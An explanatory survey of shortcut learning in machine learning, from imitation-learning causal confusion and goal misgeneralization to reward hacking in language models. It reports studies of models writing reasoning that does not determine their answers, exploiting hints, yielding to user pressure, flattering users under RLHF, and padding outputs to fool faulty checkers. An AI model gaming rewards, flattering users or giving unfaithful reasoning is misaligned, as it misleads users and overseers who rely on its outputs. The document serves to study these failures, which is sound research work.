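An agent can also learn by imitation, without any reward. A network trains on recordings of an expert and learns to predict the expert's actions from what the expert observed. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described a characteristic failure of this method in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019).

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Suppose a network learns to imitate the driver from recordings that show both the road and the dashboard. Braking lasts for a while, so in most frames where the driver is braking, the light is already on. The network can predict braking very well from the light without learning to look for pedestrians. But when the network drives the car, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so it may not brake at all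 for a pedestrian in the road. A network trained with the dashboard covered would have to use the road and would drive better, despite having less information.

The causal graph is simple:

pedestrian → braking → light

The light is an effect of the action that the network is supposed to predict. An effect can be a reliable cue, as the shadow on the lung is a sign of pneumonia whatever the classifier outputs. The light becomes misleading when the network drives, because the network's output replaces the driver's decision. This is an intervention on braking, and it removes the causal arrow from the pedestrian to braking. The light still shows whether the car is braking, but no longer whether it should be. A test on held-out recordings would miss the problem, because the expert is driving in all of them.

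De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in Atari games by displaying the previous action on the screen. Networks given this display played worse than networks without it. To find out which features mattered, the researchers trained a policy that could use different subsets of features, then chose a subset by asking the expert or by letting the policy play a few episodes.

### Robots trained on pooled data

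Many robots also learn by imitation, from recordings that laboratories have pooled. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) identifies the camera's viewpoint or the background as the wrong cue in this setting. The study examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded robot episodes from many separate datasets. Three models trained on it were told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, but all three consistently picked up a Coke can. The two tasks came from different datasets, so the models had presumably learned to choose the task from the look of the scene.

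This is the same confounding as in the pneumonia scans, with the laboratory in place of the hospital. Each laboratory has its own camera positions and its own tasks, so viewpoint predicts task in the pooled data even if the two are unrelated within each laboratory. Xing and colleagues calculate how strong the link is for two datasets of equal weight that share no viewpoints and no tasks. With u for the task and v for the viewpoint, the normalized mutual information, which runs from 0 (no link) to 1 (each determines the other), is

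Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of tasks and viewpoints within each dataset, measured as entropy in bits. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the link falls to 1/3. This overstates the protection that variety gives. The viewpoint still identifies the dataset with certainty, which rules out half of the tasks. Only overlap between the datasets removes that information.

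An experiment with a real robot arm supports this. The researchers fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained robot model, on one task filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they requested the second task from viewpoint A, the robot tended to do the first. It succeeded in 20% of trials with swapped pairings like this. After the researchers added recordings of a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, success rose to 75% and the shortcut behavior disappeared. The new recordings included neither of the swapped pairings, so the model had apparently learned that viewpoint was not a reliable guide to the task.

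Adding variety to the training data can make shortcut learning worse if that variety is correlated with the task. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. For the model they tested, success on new pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero, because each viewpoint now identified a single task.

### Why acting does not protect an agent

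Reinforcement learning exposes false cues when the agent's own actions control them, because those actions are interventions. For example, a driving network penalized for hitting pedestrians will soon collect evidence that waiting for the brake light is a mistake.

In CoinRun, the agent controls the character but not the position of the coin, which is at the right-hand end of every training level. Exploring those levels therefore cannot show the agent what happens when it reaches the end and the coin is somewhere else. In Pong, the agent can send the ball to different parts of the screen, but the opponent's paddle follows the ball.

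Sometimes an agent could separate the proxy from the goal but has little incentive to do so. The agent in the game of keys and chests could have tried leaving keys behind, but where chests were plentiful, nearly every key was useful, so this would usually have lowered its reward. By exploring, an agent learns the consequences of its actions in the situations it encounters, and in most of these it may be rewarded for pursuing either the proxy or the true goal.

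### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) turns this explanation into a theory. It calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such a level cannot penalize a policy that is optimal for the proxy. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible true return by more than C.

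In a "proxy-distinguishing distribution shift", a small share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The original CoinRun experiment is roughly the case where α is 0 and β is close to 1.

The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes the average return V over the training levels. Real training stops somewhat short of the optimum, so the theorem considers any policy within a small margin ε of it, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy in deployment and satisfies

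V(π; training) ≥ max V(training) − ε

V(π; deployment) < max V(deployment) − βC

This is because a policy that optimizes the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. Suppose 1% of training levels and all deployment levels are distinguishing, with C = 0.5. A policy can then come within 0.01 of the best training score and lose more than 0.5 in deployment. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it.

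The second theorem replaces the average with regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level θ and the return that the policy gets:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary chooses the levels to make it as large as possible. Any policy within ε of this optimum satisfies

V(π; deployment) ≥ max V(deployment) − ε

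however rare the distinguishing levels were in the original training data. The proof depends on the policy being able to observe which level it is in. Some policy is then optimal on every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including those in deployment. (Theorems about whether robust agents must learn causal models also start from limits on regret.)

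This guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose, so it doesn't help if the training program cannot move the coin. It also assumes that the reward is correct on all of those levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small grid worlds. In the first, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. The third was a version of keys and chests. They varied α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0 and 1 as reference points, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

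Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels failed in the corner and key games until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1% was enough, and in CoinRun 2% had been enough, so the share needed evidently varies by game. The regret-based methods estimated the agent's regret on each level and replayed the levels where it was highest. In the corner game, all of them worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method, which also made edited copies of high-regret levels, worked in all three games at every share above zero, but only when the researchers supplied the exact best score for each level.

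Without that information, the program had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's highest score so far. In the key game, the agent seldom scored well by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimates were unreliable. The most advanced method then did worse than ordinary training. Replay also cannot find distinguishing levels that never occur. When α was 0, the editing method could still prevent the failure if its edits could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

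## What shortcuts do language models take?

Much of the early research on shortcuts in language models used a task called natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. In the usual training data, hypotheses that follow from the premise tend to repeat its words, so a model can do well by checking how many words the two sentences share.

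In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test called HANS to expose this rule. Every hypothesis in HANS uses only words from its premise, but only half follow from it. An example would be the premise "The judge beside the senator laughed" with the hypothesis "The senator laughed". The hypothesis repeats the last three words of the premise but doesn't follow from it, because "laughed" describes the judge. A model that went by overlap alone would accept every pair and score 50%.

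*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested two older models on HANS after training them on MNLI, a large inference dataset. BERT, which Google released in 2018, scored about 84% on ordinary MNLI pairs but 52% on HANS. RoBERTa, which has nearly the same design but had more extensive pretraining, scored 74% on HANS. Although both models trained on the same pairs, they evidently relied on overlap to very different degrees.

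### Finding cues that nobody suspected

HANS worked because researchers already suspected that models relied on word overlap. UNMASK is a program that searches for such cues without human suggestions, then checks whether a trained classifier uses them.

First, a language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for the word "never". The program runs these checks on the training data and keeps the patterns that correlate with a particular label both there and in a second part of the data. In MNLI, for example, the odds that an example is labeled a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" appears as when it doesn't.

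Next, the program looks at examples where the cue is present but the correct label is a different one, to see whether the classifier still leans toward the label that usually goes with the cue. Since other features might accompany the cue, a counterfactual test follows. GPT-4o rewrites the text to remove the cue without changing the correct answer, the code confirms that the cue is gone, and a model from another company checks the meaning. The program then calculates the average change in the probability of the associated label y:

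Δp = p(y | edited text) − p(y | original text)

A clear drop means that the classifier was using something the edit removed. Of ten cues that passed the statistical stage, nine affected BERT and six affected RoBERTa. Pairs with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis had ten times the usual odds of being contradictions. This was one of the strongest correlations, but removing the pattern made little difference to either model.

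The edits are reasonably reliable, since an audit found that 94 of 100 kept the correct label. But when several cues occur together, the program usually removes them all, so Δp is an upper limit on any one cue's contribution. The method also misses cues that are hard to capture in a line of code, such as topic or style.

None of the 13 cues tested had a significant effect on classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or negative. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words that express an opinion are core features of that task. A simpler reason may be that an edit that removes "awful" but keeps the review negative will probably add another negative word, so a classifier that depended entirely on such words might still show no change.

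### Cues in the prompt

People usually give current language models a task in the prompt, sometimes with a few solved examples, instead of training a separate classifier. The prompt can then introduce its own spurious features. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys shortcuts of this kind and distinguishes preferences the model acquired in training from correlations it picks up in the examples.

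Language models learn preferences in training, such as favoring the first or last option in a multiple-choice question and favoring common words as answers. In one test, GPT-4 had to decode messages in which every letter was shifted by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. It decoded at least half of the messages with the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) but fewer than 3% of those with any other shift. The procedure is the same for every shift, so its accuracy apparently depended on how often it had seen each one.

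Labels in the examples can correlate with almost any property of the text. If all the examples that mention flowers are labeled "positive", a model may label the next sentence about flowers positive regardless of its meaning. Writing style can have the same effect, and so can word overlap between two passages, the shortcut that HANS exposed.

In 2024, Song and colleagues concluded that larger models were more prone to such shortcuts. One explanation they mention is that larger models learn more from the examples in a prompt, including any misleading patterns. Their conclusion was about the models of the time, and the results for newer models are more mixed in the tests of causal questions below.

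### Facts that skip a step

Naming the capital of the country that hosted the 2020 Summer Olympics takes two steps, from the Games to Japan and from Japan to Tokyo. But a model might answer "Tokyo" only because its training text often mentions that city together with those Games. The same shortcut would fail for 2016, when Rio de Janeiro hosted the Games but Brazil's capital was Brasília. Song and colleagues use a similar Olympic example, in which the model skips Japan and still gets the right answer.

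*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that looked for the missing step inside the network. When a model takes both steps, its internal activity includes a representation of the intermediate item, here Japan. On questions that encourage a shortcut, this representation does not form. Removing the direct shortcuts cut performance by nearly a factor of three, so much of the apparent ability to combine facts had come from associations between the first item and the last.

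Language models also take shortcuts in arithmetic. Models that answered without writing out their work often ignored the order of operands, which matters for subtraction but not for addition. They did well on problems with a fixed layout and failed when researchers shuffled the statements. Pan and colleagues also describe a more encouraging result, in which models switched after further training from guessing a plausible answer to looking up the intermediate items in sequence.

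### Written steps that don't determine the answer

Models now commonly write out their reasoning before they answer. This helps only if the answer depends on the written steps. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied how that dependence develops, using networks small enough to train from scratch and a task with a single intermediate step:

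2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic wraps around at 97, so −1 becomes 96. Call the problem e₁, the intermediate step e₂ and the correct operations f₁ and f₂. A network could learn either of two rules for the final answer:

stepwise: answer = f₂(e₂)

skip-step: answer = f₂(f₁(e₁))

Both give 96 here. To tell them apart, the researchers changed the number in the intermediate step. If the step becomes 40 − 19, a stepwise network outputs 21, while a skip-step network still outputs 96.

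Wang and colleagues also put errors into the training data. In some examples they replaced a number in the problem, and in others they replaced the number in the intermediate step, but the final answer was always correct for the original problem. Without errors, both rules fitted the data perfectly, and the networks learned the stepwise one. The researchers attribute this to simplicity bias, because the stepwise rule needs one operation and the skip-step rule needs two. Consistent with this explanation, networks kept to the stepwise rule more readily when the original problem was longer.

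The networks kept to the stepwise rule as long as errors in the intermediate step were rare. Above a certain error rate, they switched to skipping the step. With a moderate number of errors, a single network could change during training, first using the written step, then mixing the two approaches, and finally ignoring the step. It might then write a wrong step and still give the right answer.

Skipping the written steps was the harder rule in this experiment. The networks learned it because the steps in their training data were unreliable, and skipping them made predictions of the final answer more accurate. Ordinary next-token training can therefore produce a model whose answer doesn't depend on its stated reasoning, even when there is no hint to exploit. But these networks had only three layers and handled one line of arithmetic, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in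 commercial models.

### Taking the hint away

A model that receives a hint may use it to choose an answer and then write a derivation that looks sound. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines this as "shortcut reasoning" if the model answers correctly with the hint but incorrectly when the hint is removed.

In one version, the prompt began with "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by the correct answer. In another, the researchers trained a model on mathematics problems whose question numbers equaled their answers. In a third, the flaw was in the program that checked answers during training, and the researchers tested whether an answer still passed after they repaired the program.

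With this definition, nobody has to judge whether the reasoning sounds honest. But a model that copied the hint would count as reasoning faithfully if it could also have solved the problem alone. The opposite error is also possible, because the mathematics problems were hard and a model might solve one on the first attempt but fail on the second by chance. Repeating both conditions many times would reduce that error.

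Researchers can remove a hint only if they know it is there, so Zhang and colleagues tried a sign of shortcut reasoning that doesn't require knowing about the hint. They interrupted the reasoning after each step and measured how certain the model already was of its answer, using the entropy of its next-token probabilities (low entropy means that a few tokens have nearly all the probability). In shortcut reasoning, the model was often close to certain from early on, while in other cases its certainty grew over the steps.

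For comparison, GPT-4o read the written reasoning and looked for shortcuts. The measure was the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect detection. For a three-billion-parameter model that had learned to use the question numbers, early certainty scored 0.90 and GPT-4o scored 0.62. For programming problems with the professor's hint, both scored about 0.63. A model may also be certain early because a problem is easy, so early certainty is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove that the model took a shortcut.

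### Mistaking association for causation

A model can also take a shortcut on causal questions by treating any strong association as a cause. Jin and colleagues introduced one of the first large tests of this, a set of about 400,000 synthetic problems called Corr2Cause, in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2024). *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) cites Corr2Cause as evidence that language models routinely confused association with causation, but points out that it doesn't record why a model got a problem wrong.

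CausalT5k is a set of 5,147 short scenarios, each with a claim to evaluate. In one, golfers who use a certain brand of ball have better scores, but they also have more experience and train harder. A good answer would decline to credit the ball and would ask for a comparison of equally skilled players.

The researchers counted how often each model accepted a false causal claim in 1,360 scenarios where an association made the claim tempting. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 17.3% of the claims, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 12.5% and GPT-5.2 accepted 3.7%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had the lowest rate, 1.5%, although it is older than GPT-5.2. But it had helped to vet the initial scenarios that the collection grew from, which may have improved its result.

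The correct answer was "no" in all 1,360 scenarios, so a model could score perfectly by rejecting every causal claim. Geng and colleagues therefore tested the models on another 100 scenarios with a balanced mix of valid and invalid claims. Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96% of the invalid claims but accepted only 40% of the valid ones. GPT-5.2 rejected all of the invalid claims and accepted 90% of the valid ones, so its low error rate doesn't come from rejecting causal claims indiscriminately.

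Models kept their correct answers less often when the researchers pressured them to change. Across 304 scenarios, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell only from 88% to 84%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 97% to 27%. The user's disagreement is much like the professor's hint, except that it points to the wrong answer.

In another 1,000 scenarios, five models identified the flaw in the argument 77 to 91% of the time, but in about half of all cases they identified it and then ignored it in their final answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this in 55% of cases, which is hard to reconcile with its 1.5% in the larger test. The two tests used different scenarios and scoring, and neither figure is a general error rate.

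### Encoded but not expressed

A model may also have worked out more than its wrong answer shows. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) chose 80 questions whose stated evidence contradicted common sense, such as a scenario in which smoking prevents lung cancer. The questions came from CLADDER, a program that Jin and colleagues released in 2023 to turn causal graphs and probabilities into yes-or-no questions.

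Eight open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, answered only 35 to 53% of these questions correctly. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on questions where the evidence agreed with common sense. On the 80 contrary questions, the probe recovered the correct answer at least 97% of the time for every model. The answer format also made a large difference. One model with seven billion parameters scored 26% when it answered "yes" or "no" but 99% when it chose between two arrows showing the direction of the effect.

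The result for arrows is good evidence that a model can sometimes make an inference and still fail a yes-or-no question about it. The probe's 97% is weaker evidence because, as Ding and Zhang acknowledge, the direction of causation was partly tied to the format of the questions, so the probe could have been detecting the format instead. In stricter tests on a 14-billion-parameter model, the probe was right every time, but so were the model's own answers, so those tests support the probe without reproducing the gap. Changing the internal activity along the probe's direction had no detectable effect on the answers, though copying in the whole internal state from a matching commonsense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. Information that a probe can extract may therefore have little effect on the model's answers.

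### Learning the question generator

High scores on generated questions can be misleading too. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found many patterns in CLADDER that predict the answers without any causal reasoning. For one type of question, the answer depends only on whether the wording is "affects" or "does not affect". For another, comparing the first two probabilities in the text nearly always gives the answer.

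They gave superficial features like these to a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees and has no knowledge of language, and it reached 87% accuracy. Four open language models scored between 52% and 64% before training on 16,000 CLADDER questions, and all scored above 94% afterward. Training on generated causal problems can therefore greatly raise a model's score without showing that it has learned causal reasoning.

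Clarke and colleagues then tested commercial models. Deleting the background conditions and the description of the causal graph, which formal reasoning requires, lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When the researchers deleted probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but almost always got it wrong when "hard" was removed from "hard-working". On CounterBench, an independent set of causal questions with abstract names, commercial models up to GPT-5.6 Sol scored 49% to 52%, where guessing gives 50%.

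The paper concludes that leading models have most likely seen CLADDER questions in training and learned the patterns. The deletions are strong evidence that the models don't follow the formal procedure, but it is less certain that they rely on learned patterns instead. GPT-5.5 rose from 81% to 95% when it could reason before answering, and memorized patterns don't obviously explain that gain. The questions where only the word "not" matters should be easy for a model that has learned the generator's patterns. The random forest scored 100% on them, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 70%, even with reasoning.

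The CounterBench results also fit this explanation poorly. The four open models that had certainly trained on CLADDER scored 59 to 72% on CounterBench, and the random forest scored 79%. If the commercial models had learned the same patterns, they should have done better than chance. As Clarke and colleagues recognize, those models must be doing something different. The random forest's success also suggests that CounterBench has surface patterns of its own and so doesn't test reasoning alone either.

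### Newer models and causal investigations

Tests that require longer answers are harder to pass by guessing than yes-or-no questions. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models to explain the consequences of 220 imagined changes, such as a world in which smartphones never became common. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. The score combines how well the text supports its own causal links with how well it covers the important mechanisms, so it isn't a percentage of correct answers. GPT-5.4 graded the answers, which may have favored GPT-5.5 because both models come from the same company.

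*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 by letting them run experiments on simulated systems. When a question named the effect to measure, nine of 17 models scored at least 96% with at least one way of organizing the work. In a second, much harder task, the output of a system, such as a greenhouse, had dropped, and the model had 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a repair. It could adjust about 25 controls, whose causal roles the researchers had assigned at random so that general knowledge would be little help.

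A repair counted as accepted if it achieved at least 90% of the best possible improvement and came with a correct causal explanation. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. More repairs worked than came with the right explanation. The share that worked varied with what made the data misleading:

| What misleads | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
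|---|---|---|---|
| A measurement correlates with the output only through a common cause | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| One control raises the reported output but not the true one | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| Two separate causes each explain part of the loss | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The figures for the two GPT models come from only six systems of each kind, with three runs on each, so small differences between them mean little.

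According to the experiment records, Claude Opus 5.5 tested a control that acted on the real cause by itself in 59% of cases, but tried the direction that helped in only 44%. Misleading correlations may explain part of that drop. The GPT-6 models tried the right controls in the right direction nearly 90% of the time, but often missed the right dose or a necessary second control. When a model had run a repair that worked, it recommended that repair in 95% of cases.

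Correlations are still a useful place to start if experiments follow. A simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them found a working repair in 51% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. In the standard test, a model saw only its latest result and its own notes. Giving GPT-6 Astra the full history raised its acceptance rate from 41% to 56%. Many of the newest models' errors in this test therefore seem to come from difficulty searching and keeping track of evidence, although Chen and colleagues caution that it would take further experiments to separate those failures from errors of causal reasoning.

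## What if the reward itself favors the shortcut?

The CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal even though their reward was correct. Designers can also get the reward wrong, and then a system can do what training rewards without doing what anybody wanted.

This happens often with language models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Developers use a stand-in, such as a second network that predicts which answer people would prefer (a reward model) or a program that runs tests on submitted code.

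| Example | Is the reward correct? | What the trained system does | Reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent runs past the coin in CoinRun | Yes | Pursues a proxy goal and loses reward when the coin moves | No |
| A reward model gives higher scores to long or agreeable answers | No, it relies on a spurious feature | Writes long or flattering answers and scores well | Yes |
| A set of tests passes some faulty programs | No, it accepts some wrong answers | Submits more programs that pass but don't work | Yes |

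Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve, or that harm, the intended objective. One way to distinguish it from goal misgeneralization is to check the measured reward after the failure. The CoinRun agent's reward drops, but a flattering chatbot's reward stays high, so its problem shows up only in a separate measure of quality. The two failures also need different fixes. Training on more varied levels helped in CoinRun, but training a chatbot on more prompts with the same faulty reward model would probably just produce more flattery.

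A flawed reward does not necessarily lead to reward hacking, because a checker may accept wrong answers that a model rarely gives. In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether training makes such answers more common.

### How a reward model picks up a spurious feature

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt x and ask people which answer is better. The reward model r gives each answer a score. Under the usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends on the difference between the scores:

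P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training a reward model r minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). This is the loss of an ordinary classifier that predicts which answer won. If the longer answer usually won, giving weight to length lowers the loss, even if people chose those answers for their content.

*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) summarizes a theory of how this happens in DPO, which trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. According to the theory, the model's reliance on a spurious feature depends on how much more of that feature chosen answers have on average than rejected ones, and on how strongly the feature correlates with the core features.

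Sometimes the people who compare answers do favor the unwanted feature. If they prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model that scores agreement highly predicts their choices correctly. Agreement is then spurious only relative to what the developers wanted, such as true answers.

### How training amplifies it

The developers next train the language model to earn high scores while staying fairly close to its original behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze what this does to sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each answer with probability

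π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y))

where π_base is the original model and β is the strength of the optimization. Answers with higher scores become more common at the expense of the rest.

Training can amplify a mild preference for agreement. Suppose, as an invented example, that people choose the agreeable answer in 60% of pairs that are otherwise equal. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a score difference of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. If the original model endorses a false claim 20% of the time, the trained model does so 27% of the time at β = 1 and 65% at β = 5.

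This example gives every agreeable answer the same score. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, sycophancy rises exactly when agreement correlates positively with e^(βr) among the original model's answers to prompts with false claims. Because of the exponential, when β is large, a few agreeable answers with very high scores can make sycophancy rise even if agreeable answers score lower on average. The formula also implies that a model that never endorses false claims will not start to, since training only changes how often the model gives answers it could already give. In the paper's experiments, reward models often scored agreement above correction, and the difference between the two scores predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall.

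### Training a reward model to ignore known shortcuts

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, treat these problems as shortcut learning and try to correct several at once. Their method, PRISM, first measures the suspected features of each answer. A program counts characters and calculates how varied the vocabulary is, and GPT-4o rates traits such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. The method then adds two terms to the usual loss:

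loss = −average of log σ(Δr − λ₁K) + λ₂R

Δr is the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. K is near 1 when the two answers are alike in the measured features and near 0 when they are very different. Subtracting K gives more weight to pairs that are alike, where the shortcut cannot explain which answer was chosen. R is the sum of the squared correlations between the reward and each feature, so it directly penalizes the reward model for following those features. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two terms.

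PRISM averaged 87.8% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models choose the better of two answers, compared with 87.0% for the best competing method. With the same eight-billion-parameter base model, PRISM scored 68.3% on difficult chat questions and 93.1% on reasoning, while ordinary training scored 65.1% and 86.4%. On RM-Bench, which includes misleading differences in style, PRISM scored 71.0% and the next best model 70.1%. An ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length and more weakly with tone and sycophancy, while PRISM's correlations with all three were close to zero.

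PRISM improves only slightly on other methods. On the hardest RM-Bench comparisons, it scored 46.9%, while one competitor reached 53.0% and guessing would give about 50%. A score below chance suggests that some misleading cue still affected the reward. GPT-4o's ratings also covered helpfulness, which a good reward should presumably track, so some of the correlations PRISM suppresses may not be spurious.

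Low correlations on a fixed set of answers are also limited evidence, because training leads a language model to write different answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a length penalty from the reward while training a three-billion-parameter model. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Without the penalty, neither its confidence nor its accuracy changed. The paper proves that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish removing a bias from shifting the pressure onto another feature. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported the evidence needed to distinguish the two. Ye and colleagues did train language models with PRISM and found higher win rates with moderate length. This is better evidence than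 the correlations, but win rates and length would not necessarily reveal a change in confidence.

### A correct final answer and an unnecessary search

A reward can score every final answer correctly without measuring how the model reached it. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with a seven-billion-parameter model that could search the web or run Python code. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for Python. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

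In each training run, the researchers added one cue to every question of one kind. The cue carried no information about which tool a question required. Three cues suggested searching: a made-up web-index label, a "reference" tag, and an instruction to put the final answer between markers. Three others, such as the header of a Python notebook, suggested programming.

For the counterfactual test, the researchers gave the trained model the same questions with and without the cue. These are the search rates on mathematics problems after training with a cue on the factual questions:

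| Cue | Harder problems (DeepMath): with cue / without | Simpler problems (GSM8K): with cue / without |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
| Answer-format instruction | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |
| "Reference" tag | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. In models trained without a cue, adding one at test time raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points. There was no comparable effect for the Python tool. In models trained on the mathematics problems with a programming cue, adding the cue to factual questions changed Python use by −0.3 to +5.2 points, and the changes were about the same size in models trained without the cue.

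These searches did not raise the reward, so they are not reward hacking in the usual sense. The model solved 83.0% of the simpler problems with the web-index label and 84.4% without it, so the habit would have been barely noticeable in a test that scored only final answers. The case is closer to CoinRun, where the reward also did little to favor the right rule.

Yang and colleagues suggest that such a shortcut forms only once the model is competent with the tool. During training, accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. But the programming cues might have been less likely to suggest using a tool, so the researchers swapped the cues. Programming cues on the factual questions raised unneeded searches by at most 3.5 points, and search cues on the mathematics problems had no clear effect on Python use.

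The swap is good evidence that the cue's meaning matters, because learning the factual task was not enough to produce a large effect with a mismatched cue. The evidence that competence is required is much weaker. It compares one task the model learned with one it didn't, and the two also differ in subject, tool and probably how much the tool helps. The untrained model already solved more than half of the harder mathematics problems, so calling Python may have added little reward. In that case, the effect would depend on whether training reinforced the use of the tool, regardless of how good the model was at the task.

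A better test would vary the model's competence within a single task, for example by measuring the cue's effect at several points in training, or by using mathematics problems on which the model does learn to benefit from Python. The study also used only one model, 30 training steps and one run per cue, so some of the differences between cues may be due to chance.

The effect depended on how reliably the cue appeared with the search task. With the answer-format instruction, the increase on harder problems was 21.7 points when the cue appeared only on factual questions, 11.7 points when 80% of its appearances were on such questions, and zero when 70% were. There may be a threshold between 70% and 80%, but each level was tested in only one run.

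Penalizing unnecessary calls nearly eliminated the habit. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each call was needed, and each one it judged unnecessary reduced the reward by 0.5. The cue then raised searches by at most 0.3 points, with little or no loss of accuracy on the mathematics problems. Those figures don't show whether the model still searched when a factual question required it. Any errors the judge makes also become errors in the reward.

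### Checkers that accept wrong answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and returns the reward. The checker's errors are hard to measure without an exact standard for comparison. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) therefore created a task whose true reward they could calculate exactly. A model had to cite the features of a request that explained why a set of access rules allowed or blocked it. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could work out which features determined each decision.

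The researchers then trained a four-billion-parameter model with deliberately faulty checkers. One tested whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. Its measured reward ended at 0.940, while its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact reward instead raised the true reward to 0.871.

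A checker that looked only at the decision to allow or block gave full marks almost immediately, so there was nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps. Random errors weakened learning without encouraging padding. The padding checker did harm in all ten replication runs, but the amount varied and exceeded two standard errors in only seven.

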